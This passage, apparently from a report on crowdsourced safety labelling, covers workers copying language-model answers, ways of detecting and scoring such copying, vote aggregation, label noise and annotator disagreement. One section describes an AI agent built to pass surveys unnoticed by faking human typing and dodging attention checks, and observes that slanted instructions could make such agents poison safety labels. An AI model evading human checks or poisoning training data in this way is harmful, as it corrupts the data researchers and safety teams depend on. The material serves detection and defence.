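Keystroke records supported the estimate. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the summaries, but pasting alone is weak evidence that they used a language model, since many had pasted parts of the abstract. Under the stricter threshold, the classifier flagged 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract, and none of the five summaries that workers had typed in full.

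If workers copied labels from a model at this rate, and a requester collected five labels per comment, copied labels would be the majority on roughly 20–43% of comments. But the estimate may not apply to multiple-choice labels. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a model. A worker could save several minutes by pasting an abstract into ChatGPT, but almost no time by pasting in a comment that takes ten seconds to judge. Some models also refuse to label toxic text. However, programs that operate a web browser can now do the copying, and requesters can't use writing style to detect copied multiple-choice answers.

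### Discouraging the use of models

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific a month later and estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model. The researchers then tried to reduce this in an experiment with 720 workers. They asked some workers directly not to use a model and asked others only to use their own words. They also made copying harder for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table gives the estimated percentage of workers who used a model under each combination.

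| | No obstacle | Abstract as image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No request** | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| **Indirect request** | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| **Direct request** | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking workers not to use language models, and also making the models harder to use, cut use by almost half. Showing the text as an image is probably a weaker obstacle today, because current models can read screenshots. Disabling copy and paste removes one of the best clues that a worker has used a model.

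The machine-written summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they were much more alike. The direct request also seems to have made honest work slightly worse, since summaries that looked human kept fewer keywords when workers had received it. Banning models may therefore lower the quality of the text, though a requester who wants independent opinions has more reason to accept that.

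Asking workers afterwards whether they used a model is unreliable. Veselovsky and colleagues had strong evidence that 31 workers had used one, such as an impossibly fast finish or pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 admitted it. When Janet Xu of Stanford and two colleagues surveyed about 800 Prolific participants, 34% said they had used a model to help with open-ended survey questions. The low rate of admission in the first study is a reason to treat this figure as a minimum. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that fewer than 10% did so very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many said they used a model when the instructions were unclear. Clearer instructions might therefore prevent some of this use, and would improve the other answers too.

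### What researchers notice and do

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed it. Researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to take part. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in the survey.

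Among the 44, the most common signs were a style typical of AI and an unusually fast finish, each mentioned by 28 researchers. Fourteen had noticed that different workers gave very similar answers. Only five had used automatic detectors. Some signs are hard to mistake. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Prolific participant's answer that included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But judging style is subjective, and a worker can ask a model to write casually.

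Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem, but ten of those 41 took no precautions, and five of the ten said they had not known what to do. The other 31 mostly relied on warnings (21 researchers) and attention checks (19). Only ten disabled copy and paste. When they found suspicious answers, 25 of the 44 excluded them, 12 kept them with a flag, and six kept them as normal. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, and seven withheld payment. An honest worker whose formal writing style raised suspicion would have little chance of proving that the work was their own.

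### Automated respondents

A worker who pastes a question into ChatGPT still has to be present, but *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program Westwood built that completes whole surveys by itself. One part reads the web page and enters the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other uses a language model, here OpenAI's o4-mini, to choose answers that fit an invented person and that person's earlier answers.

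Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks, 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. Another question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The program typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. A one-sentence instruction never to be negative about China cut the share of answers naming China as America's main military rival from 86% to 12%. A similar instruction could presumably make a program label every attack on a chosen group as harmless, which would make the poisoning described in the previous section much cheaper.

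The study won a prize from the journal that published it (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026), but did not show that such programs were common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey page is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that verifies identities, inspects devices and tracks accounts across many studies. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Still, the objection is sound, and Westwood himself noted that an attacker would need accounts and have to be selected for the survey.

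Prolific now offers requesters an authenticity check for written answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that, in Prolific's own study, the check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. However, a check that wrongly flags 2% of people would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 124.

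*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) is the best independent comparison. The researchers first tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people they had met in person. People often failed some of the tests, so a high failure rate on those would not have been evidence of AI use. The five most useful tests included checking for unnatural typing patterns and hiding instructions in transparent text, which a program reads but a person doesn't see. At least one of these five was failed by 2.4% of the people and by every commercial agent working from simple instructions.

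On Prolific, 6.0% of participants failed at least one test, not significantly different from the rate among people the researchers had met. The rate was 10.8% on CloudResearch's own panel, 19.6% at Qualtrics and 41.0% in a sample that CloudResearch recruited from Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting text. Verasight, a survey company with an interest in the matter, cites a Prolific-funded study that detected agents in 11–16% of Mechanical Turk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. Mechanical Turk had by far the highest rate in both studies, though the studies differ on how high it was.

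An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that avoided detection. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. That makes fraud unprofitable for now, but this will change if the running cost falls below the payment. The results are also less reassuring for labelling than for surveys, because the most effective single test examined typing, and workers who only tick boxes don't type. A requester could ask for a short written reason, or hide instructions in some of the comments.

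### Scoring labels without known answers

It is also possible to look for copying in the labels themselves. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that measures how much a worker's labels have in common with other workers' labels beyond what a language model could have supplied. The requester doesn't need to know any correct answers. For yes-or-no labels, the method works as follows:

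1. The requester gets a language model to label the comments, and sorts them into those the model called harmful and those it called harmless.
2. For each comment that a worker labelled, the requester picks another worker who labelled it. The first worker gains a point if their labels match.
3. The requester then picks a different comment from the same pile that the second worker labelled. The first worker loses a point if their label on the original comment matches the second worker's label on this one.
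4. The worker's score is the average over each pile, weighted by the size of the pile.

Suppose the model labeled 100 comments harmless and one worker copied every label. A second worker read the comments and flagged 20 as harmful. The copier matches the second worker on 80% of comments, but would also match on 80% if the copier's labels were shuffled among the comments, so the copier scores zero. A third worker also read the comments and flagged 20, including 12 that the second worker had flagged. The third worker matches the second on 84% of comments, but would match on only 68% on average after shuffling, so the third worker scores 0.16. Simple agreement would hardly have distinguished the copier from the third worker.

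The method assumes that, after accounting for the model's labels, people who read the comments agree more with one another than copiers agree with them or with other copiers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this assumption with five models, including GPT-4. It generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers, but using a different model often left part of the copiers' agreement unexplained. A requester who doesn't know which model workers use can calculate a score for each likely model and take the lowest. The method also assumes that copiers are lazy, so it may miss a worker who reads every comment and then deliberately mixes their own opinion with the model's.

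To measure performance, the researchers replaced some of the workers in existing sets of human labels with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater.

| Labels | Simple agreement | Score without the model's labels | Score with the model's labels |
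|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Preferred response | 65% | 70% | 85% |

On the three kinds of harm label, most of the improvement came from subtracting chance matches, and the model's labels added only one or two percentage points. The model's labels helped much more when workers chose between two responses, the kind of data used to train preference models. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds on this task, the score without the model's labels did worse than a coin toss, at 43% or less, so it tended to rank cheaters above honest workers.

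These figures depend on treating all the original workers as honest, which nobody could check. Some of them scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had received difficult comments. A low score therefore justifies reviewing someone's work, but not refusing payment. An honest worker who agreed with the model on everything would score zero, and newer models could make this more common. If a model becomes clearly better than people at a task, any agreement among workers that its labels don't explain may come mostly from shared mistakes, and the method would then reward those mistakes.

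### When model use matters

Some uses of a model are harmless, such as translating the instructions or correcting the grammar in a written explanation of a label. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers about crowd workers' use of models. Of the 120 who gave an opinion, only 14 thought that workers should never use them, and about half accepted some assistance, most often with editing. Xu accepts workers using a model to express an opinion they already have, but not borrowing its account of what people think.

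For prescriptive labelling, a label copied from a language model may be perfectly good, because the requester wants the policy applied correctly, not the worker's opinion. But the requester still pays a person for a label that a model could have supplied more cheaply, and loses the independent errors that make several labels better than one. Copying defeats the purpose of descriptive labelling, which is to learn what people think.

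Using a language model can also spoil examples that workers write. Xu and her colleagues compared machine-written answers with human answers from before ChatGPT and found that the human answers were more emotional and contained more dehumanising language about social groups. A developer collecting hateful messages needs that language, and a model would tend to tone it down.

Copying does the most harm when a developer uses human labels to decide whether a model can replace human labellers. Suppose a model agrees with people's own judgments on 70% of comments, but workers have copied 40% of the "human" labels from that model. The measured agreement will be 82%, and the developer may dismiss the workers who were still labelling comments themselves.

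## Combining several answers into one label

A requester who cannot remove every careless worker can still get accurate labels by collecting several answers on each comment and combining them. This is the last safeguard for premise 3, and how well it works can largely be calculated. The calculation assumes that each comment has a right answer, but some comments do not.

### How many workers equal one expert

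In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers five language tasks that experts had already done. Workers rated the emotions in news headlines and the similarity of pairs of words. They also judged whether one sentence followed from another, which of two events happened first, and which sense of "president" a passage used. Ten workers answered each item, and all 21,690 answers cost $25.82.

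For the headlines, the researchers averaged ratings from small groups of workers and measured how well the averages correlated with experts' ratings. It took four workers on average to match one expert, but the number varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert.

On the other tasks, the majority of ten workers chose the right order of events 94% of the time and judged 89.7% of the sentence pairs correctly. Experts had agreed with one another on 91–96% of such pairs. The workers disagreed with the experts about the meaning of "president" in only one of 177 passages, where the experts had wrongly marked the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

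Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the ratings of new headlines. For five of the seven scales, it did better when trained on one worker's rating per headline than when trained on one expert's ratings. The researchers suggest that one expert's habits affected all of that expert's ratings, while each set of worker ratings came from several people whose habits partly cancelled out. All five tasks needed only ordinary reading skills, so the figure of four workers per expert may not apply to harder judgements.

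### Majority voting

Suppose each worker is right about 90% of comments, and one worker's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority of three is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are. With *p* as the chance that one worker is right, the chance that the majority is right is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

The 3 is there because any of the three workers could be the one who is wrong. With five workers, the majority is right if at most two are wrong:

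*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² = 99.1%

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, calculated how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the accuracy of the workers. If each worker is right 70% of the time, using three workers instead of one raises accuracy to 78%, but if each is right only 40% of the time, it lowers accuracy to 35%. Adding workers therefore makes the wrong label more likely on types of comment that most people misread.

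A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best worker. If three workers are right 90%, 75% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 85.5% of the time, so the requester would do better to use the best worker alone.

### When harm is rare

Whether a label that is right 99.1% of the time is good enough depends largely on how many comments are harmful. Suppose 2% of 10,000 comments are harmful, and each worker correctly labels 90% of the harmful comments and 90% of the harmless ones. A single worker would correctly flag 180 of the 200 harmful comments but wrongly flag 980 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so only 16% of the "harmful" labels would be correct.

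| Workers per comment | Majority is right | Harmful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | "Harmful" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 194 | 274 | 41% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 198 | 84 | 70% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 199 | 27 | 88% |

The extra workers find only 19 more harmful comments, so nearly all the benefit comes from removing false alarms. Removing them matters for rare harms because a classifier learns what harm looks like only from the flagged comments. With one worker per comment, five out of six flagged comments would be harmless.

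Raising the base rate of harmful items is a cheaper remedy than adding workers. Wulczyn and colleagues raised the share of attacks in their Wikipedia data to 11.7% by collecting comments from blocked users. At that rate, 54% of the "harmful" labels from a single 90% accurate worker would be correct, compared with 82% of those from a majority vote of three such workers.

The table probably underestimates attentive workers, who rarely mistake small talk for a threat. Two of Redwood's annotators disagreed on only 0.39% of ordinary passages. If each had wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, they would have disagreed on about 18%. When only 2% of comments are harmful, a worker who finds 90% of them and flags only 0.2% of harmless comments still produces "harmful" labels that are 90% correct. For rare harms, a requester should therefore check how often workers flag harmless comments, because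 overall accuracy does not show this.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority voting counts every worker's vote equally. A requester with plenty of gold questions can instead measure each worker's error rates and weight their votes accordingly. When Snow and colleagues did this, accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence pairs and 3.4 on the order of events.

The error rates can also be estimated without knowing any right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for doing this, developed for medical records, where different observers may record different things about the same patient. The model gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each true label. For yes-or-no labels, the shares of harmful and harmless comments that the worker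 flags determine the whole matrix.

The true labels would reveal the confusion matrices, and the confusion matrices would help to find the true labels, but the requester starts with neither. The method therefore guesses the labels and alternates between two steps:

1. It treats the current labels as correct and estimates each worker's confusion matrix from them, along with the base rate.
2. It treats those estimates as correct and recalculates the probability that each comment is harmful.

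The first guess is usually the majority vote, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose that workers A, B and C have each labelled the same 100 comments as part of a larger job with many other workers. The majority votes make 50 of these comments harmful and 50 harmless. Step 1 compares each worker's answers with those votes:

| Worker | Flagged, of 50 "harmful" comments | Flagged, of 50 "harmless" comments |
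|---|---|---|
| A | 45 (90%) | 5 (10%) |
| B | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |
| C | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |

One of the 100 comments had answers only from these three. A flagged it and the others did not, so the majority vote made it harmless. Step 2 reconsiders it. Half of the comments are harmful, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A is nine times as likely to flag a harmful comment as a harmless one, so A's answer multiplies the odds by 9. B leaves 40% of harmful comments unflagged and 60% of harmless ones, so B's answer multiplies the odds by 40/60, or 2/3, and C's does the same:

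1 × 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1 that the comment is harmful, a probability of 80%, because the reliable worker's answer outweighed the answers of the two poor workers.

In the next round, this comment counts as 0.8 of a harmful comment and 0.2 of a harmless one. If nothing else changed, A's estimated rate of false alarms would fall from 10% to 8.5%, so A's answers would count for more. The base rate also affects the result. If only 10% of the comments were harmful, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and the same three answers would give a probability of 31%.

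Having two error rates per worker is especially useful when harm is rare. A worker who never flags anything is then right about most comments, so a method that weighted workers by overall accuracy would give that worker's answers a lot of weight. In the Dawid-Skene model, those answers leave the odds unchanged, because the worker is equally likely to leave a harmful or a harmless comment unflagged.

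*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation of workers who missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms. With three answers per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. Weighting workers by overall accuracy did no better than majority voting. But two of the twelve simulated workers were deliberately unhelpful. In a version without those two, and with errors that did not depend on the true label, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points.

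Later methods mostly add to this model or speed it up. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) presents a version that gives similar results in fewer rounds. GLAD also estimates each item's difficulty. *Deep learning from crowds* (2017) skips the combined label and trains a neural network directly on each annotator's answers. The original Dawid-Skene model remains a reasonable default. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) cites a survey of 17 aggregation algorithms that found the model generally reliable.

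### When Dawid-Skene fails

The model needs enough answers from each worker to estimate that worker's two error rates. The average Wikipedia annotator judged about 285 comments. In a random sample, only two or three of these would have been attacks, far too few to estimate what share of attacks a worker notices. In the enriched data, the average annotator saw about 33 attacks.

The model also needs several answers per comment. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, point out that with only one, it rates every worker as perfect, because the "majority" is the worker's own answer. They add that requesters rarely collect more than three to five answers, and that the gains over majority voting are then small. The gain was modest even in a real crowd-labelled collection with about nine answers per photograph, where classifiers trained on majority votes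 had an F1 of 0.433, compared with 0.447 for Dawid-Skene labels and 0.512 for the collection's final, corrected labels.

More answers do not help if workers make the same mistakes. The model assumes that, once the true label is fixed, one worker's error makes another's no more likely. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine language models depart from this. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula for repeated attacks by the same worker applies here too, and it gives the number of independent votes that nine such judges are worth:

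9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than majority voting on this dataset (70.7% against 72.0%), but about as well or slightly better on two others.

People did better than the models. Kohli estimates that ten human answers were worth between four and six independent ones, depending on the dataset. But this may overstate how well people did, because the correct answer was defined as the majority answer of 100 people. Any mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

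Dawid-Skene cannot correct mistakes that workers share because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If B and C both label every quoted slur as abuse, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy, and a careful worker who disagrees gets a worse confusion matrix. Workers who copy the same language model also raise each other's estimated accuracy. Premise 3 is therefore safe from mistakes that workers make separately, provided the requester pays for enough answers. To address shared mistakes, the requester needs clearer instructions, different workers or some answers from a more reliable source.

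### One label each or several

Each extra answer on an old comment costs as much as a first answer on a new one. Sheng and colleagues studied which is the better choice by adding random errors to the labels of 12 existing datasets and training simple classifiers on them. On one dataset, collecting more labels for existing examples was better when labels were right 60% of the time and there were already 100 examples, while labeling new examples was better when labels were right 80% of the time and there were only 50.

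Later work mostly favours labelling new examples over relabelling old ones, at least when new examples are free. Khetan and colleagues proved that, with their training method, one label per example is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. To judge workers without a second label, the method trains a classifier on the raw labels, compares each worker's answers with the classifier's predictions, and then retrains with more weight on the workers who agree with it. The risk for safety data is that a worker who notices subtle harms that the classifier misses would look unreliable.

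*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways of using a fixed total of 12,000 real crowd answers to train three language models of different sizes to detect offensive statements. The average score was 81.5 with one answer on each of 12,000 statements, and 80.4 with three answers on each of 4,000. Labelling three times as many examples once each also gave better results on the paper's other tasks. A compromise was to label 10,000 statements once and use the remaining answers on the 1,000 that were hardest for the model to fit. This scored 81.6, practically the same as labelling everything once.

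When harm is rare, requesters can save even more money by collecting extra answers on only some comments. In the example with 10,000 comments, collecting three answers on each would take 30,000 answers and label 194 harmful and 274 harmless comments as harmful. Collecting one answer on each, and two more only on the 1,160 comments that the first worker flagged, would take 12,320 answers and label 178 harmful and 186 harmless comments as harmful. The requester would lose 16 harmful comments that the first worker missed, but would cut the cost by 59% and have fewer false alarms.

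*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a more general version, in which the requester keeps asking for answers on an item until confidence in the combined label is high enough or the number of answers reaches a fixed maximum. Sheng and colleagues found that requesting more answers based only on worker disagreement used most of the budget on a few examples and never collected more answers for those on which the first few workers all gave the same wrong answer. They got better results by also considering how few answers an example had and how uncertain the classifier's prediction was.

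Collecting several labels per example is easier to justify when the examples take a long time to produce. Redwood's contractors took an average of 20 minutes to write a passage that fooled the original classifier. If judging a passage takes a minute, collecting three labels instead of one raises the total time per passage from 21 minutes to 23. It would be odd to skip the extra labels to save two minutes, especially as many of the passages turned out to contain no injury.

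For test data, *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that collecting one label per example is the best way to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate, if the budget is large enough. Wrong labels shrink the gap between the classifiers' measured scores, and taking the majority of three labels instead of a single label widens it again by a factor of at most 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many examples improves precision by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The result assumes that workers are right more often than not and that their mistakes do not favour the worse classifier.

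Dorner and Hardt make an exception for requesters who need to know a classifier's actual error rate. Safety teams often need it to decide whether a filter is good enough to use. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to be wrong 10% of the time.

### How wrong labels affect the classifier

A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose that among comments with a certain wording, a share *h* really are harmful. The ideal classifier flags that wording if *h* is above 50%. Now suppose workers give the wrong answer at the same rate *e* for harmful and harmless comments. The share of these comments with a "harmful" label is then

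*h*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *h*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*h*

If *e* is below one half, the wrong labels pull this share from *h* towards 50%, but it is still above 50% exactly when *h* is. The ideal decision boundary therefore does not change. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) credits this result to earlier papers and argues that deep neural networks are also robust to such errors.

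This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which five out of six "harmful" labels were wrong, because the amount of data differs. With unlimited examples, a classifier would learn that 90% of comments containing a certain threat are labeled "harmful", compared with 10% of small talk. With only 180 of the 1,160 flagged comments correctly flagged, that threat may appear just once or twice, and the classifier may learn nothing from it.

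Unequal error rates move the boundary even with unlimited data. Suppose workers miss a share *m* of harmful comments and wrongly flag a share *f* of harmless ones. The share with a "harmful" label is then *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*h*, which is above 50% only if

*h* > (0.5 − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

If workers miss 30% of harmful comments and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, the classifier will flag only comments with more than a 67% chance of being harmful (0.4 / 0.6). It will let through wordings that are harmful 60% of the time. If workers instead miss 10% and wrongly flag 30%, it will flag anything with more than a 33% chance of being harmful. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) confirms that a classifier that is optimal for labels like these is not optimal for the true ones, except in special cases.

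A developer who knows the error rates can correct for this without buying new labels. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) explains that a model trained on noisy labels makes the same decisions as one trained on clean labels if it has the right threshold. In the first example, that means flagging comments that score above 40% instead of 50%.

The correction is harder at the low thresholds that some safety teams use. If workers are wrong 10% of the time in both directions, a classifier that has learned their labels perfectly will give even an obviously harmless comment a score of 10%. Redwood rejected passages with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. At a 10% error rate, a true risk of 0.2% would appear as 10.16%, and a true risk of 1% as 10.8%. A small mistake in estimating the workers' error rate would be larger than the difference between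 those two scores.

All of this assumes that workers are equally likely to misjudge any comment with the same true label, but some comments are much harder to judge than others. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that uneven errors leave the ideal classifier unchanged only if the right label remains the most common one for every kind of example. If most workers mistake a particular coded insult for a compliment, the classifier will learn to label it as a compliment.

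Developers can train on the combined label or on the individual answers, and can try both if they keep every answer. Keeping the split among annotators, not just the majority's answer, helped with the Wikipedia comments. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, it helped when labels were right 60% of the time but not when they were right 80% of the time. Cheng and Duchi (2025) proved in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* that the combined label can be safer. When a model is too simple to match the true proportions, training on individual answers may put its boundary in the wrong place, however much data it has. Training on majorities can still find the best boundary, because the model only has to put each comment on the right side of it.

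### Breaking ties towards "harmful"

If two workers disagree about a comment, the requester has to break the tie. A safety team may label every tied comment harmful because it would rather delete a harmless comment than leave up a threat. Redwood sent ties in its test data to a more trusted annotator, but that requires a third answer.

The number of false alarms the cautious rule adds depends on how often workers wrongly flag harmless comments. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 comments are harmful and two workers are each right 90% of the time. They will split on 36 harmful comments and 1,764 harmless ones. Calling every tie harmful catches those 36 but adds 1,764 false alarms, or 49 for each harmful comment. The rule makes sense only if missing a harmful comment is at least 49 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. That may be true of instructions for making a weapon, but it is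 unlikely to be true of rude remarks. If each worker still catches 90% of harmful comments but wrongly flags only 0.2% of harmless ones, they will split on about 39 harmless comments, and the rule will add roughly one false alarm for each harmful comment it catches.

A classifier trained on these labels will become more cautious too. When two workers who are each right 90% of the time have their ties resolved this way, their combined labels miss 1% of harmful comments and wrongly flag 19% of harmless ones. By the formula for unequal errors, the classifier will flag anything with more than about a 39% chance of being harmful. The team could get the same effect by training on balanced labels and lowering the classifier's threshold to match. It could then adjust the threshold without recombining the labels and retraining.

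The false alarms would also be more common for some kinds of text than others. Two workers are more likely to disagree about a history worksheet that quotes a slur than about a comment on the weather. If every tie counts as harmful, the classifier will learn to remove such worksheets.

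## Disagreement among annotators and who gets to label

Two annotators who disagree about a history worksheet may both have read it carefully and reported what they think. Premise 3 then holds, but the requester still has two labels and needs one. Premise 4 is that the people who happen to take the job are the ones whose judgement should count. Attention checks and error-correcting aggregation can't test that premise, because they treat disagreement as error.

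### Three sources of disagreement

The Apple study *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides disagreement by cause. Annotators may fail to do the task as asked, the policy may be ambiguous, or annotators may hold different values.

An annotator can appear careful without doing the assigned task. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him frighten his ex-wife, and the chatbot refuses. The instructions ask whether the chatbot's reply is harmful, but one annotator judges the whole exchange and marks it harmful. She does the same with every such conversation and passes every attention check. Her labels are not evidence that anyone objects to refusals, so the remedy is better training and quality control.

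Annotators who understand the task can still disagree when the policy is ambiguous. Suppose a user says that members of an ethnic minority are criminals, and the chatbot responds by asking about the user's weekend plans. The policy forbids endorsing hateful views. One annotator thinks that changing the subject is not endorsement, while another thinks that leaving the remark unchallenged is endorsement. They may still agree about what the chatbot should have said. The policy's author can resolve this disagreement by stating whether changing the subject counts as endorsement.

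Annotators with different values may disagree even when the task and the policy are clear. Suppose a policy forbids replies that seriously harm a religious group. A user asks whether the founder of a religion invented his revelations, and the chatbot politely sets out the sceptical historians' case. A believer may see the reply as an insult to something sacred and therefore a serious harm, while a sceptic may think that an argument harms nobody. Annotator training will not resolve this disagreement unless it teaches one of them to give the other's answer. Somebody has to decide which view the classifier should follow, or how to take account of both.

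Ambiguous wording and differing values are not always separable causes of disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". If annotators disagree about whether a speech in favour of lower taxes meets this standard, the wording is too vague. But whoever writes the policy cannot make it precise without deciding how much equality matters compared with freedom, which is what the annotators disagree about.

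A six-to-four vote doesn't show why the annotators disagreed. Taking the majority's answer may be reasonable if the four misread the instructions. But if the policy is ambiguous, a majority vote doesn't clarify it, and if the annotators hold conflicting values, the result depends on who was recruited.

### The DICES ratings

Studying such disagreements requires far more ratings per example than usual. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected them at Google for 1,340 conversations of up to five turns, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one set of 990 conversations, each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 annotators in the United States and India. Each of 123 Americans rated all of the other 350.

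The researchers planned the American pool as 12 equal groups, combining three age bands with four ethnic groups. They later removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 annotators who remained, 57 were women. The group included 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 25 white and 13 multiracial annotators. Ages were less evenly spread, with 49 people from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 from Generation X or older.

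Annotators answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political positions, and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the rating unsafe. Of the 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. At the median time of two minutes per rating, the full set would take about 1,200 hours. That is more than a third of the time estimated for the Wikipedia data, which has over 300 times as many examples.

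Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and disagreed with the majority of annotators on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" where the majority chose "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. This does not show that the annotators were wrong. The experts write the guidelines, so they are better judges of what the company's policy means, but not of what the chatbot's users find harmful.

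*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how groups can differ. A person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when they get back. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and eight were unsure. Among Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% among white annotators. At these rates, a majority of three annotators would call the conversation unsafe about 78% of the time if all three were Black and about 30% of the time if all three were white.

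These percentages come from only 23 Black and 25 white people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation as an illustration, and most gaps are smaller. To estimate typical differences, they used a regression that accounts for how bad each conversation is and how strict each annotator is. Across all 1,340 conversations, neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the combination did. East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to call a conversation unsafe, whereas South Asian women were more likely to do so than white annotators of either sex. Age mattered too, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to the text, older annotators gave fewer safe ratings, but according to a caption, they gave fewer unsafe ones.

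Letting the effect of ethnicity vary with the other characteristics improved the model only slightly. The share of variation explained by factors other than the individual annotator or conversation rose from 28.1% to 29.7%. That share includes the effect of which batch of conversations people rated, which was larger than any demographic effect.

### A group's average and its members' views

A difference between two groups' averages is weak evidence of whether the people in each group agree. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore measured agreement within each group, using Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement between its members and everyone else, using a version of alpha for pairs from different groups. They then divided within-group agreement by cross-group agreement, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The table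 lists the combinations of ethnicity and gender that stood out among the 104 DICES annotators.

| Group | People | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latino women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
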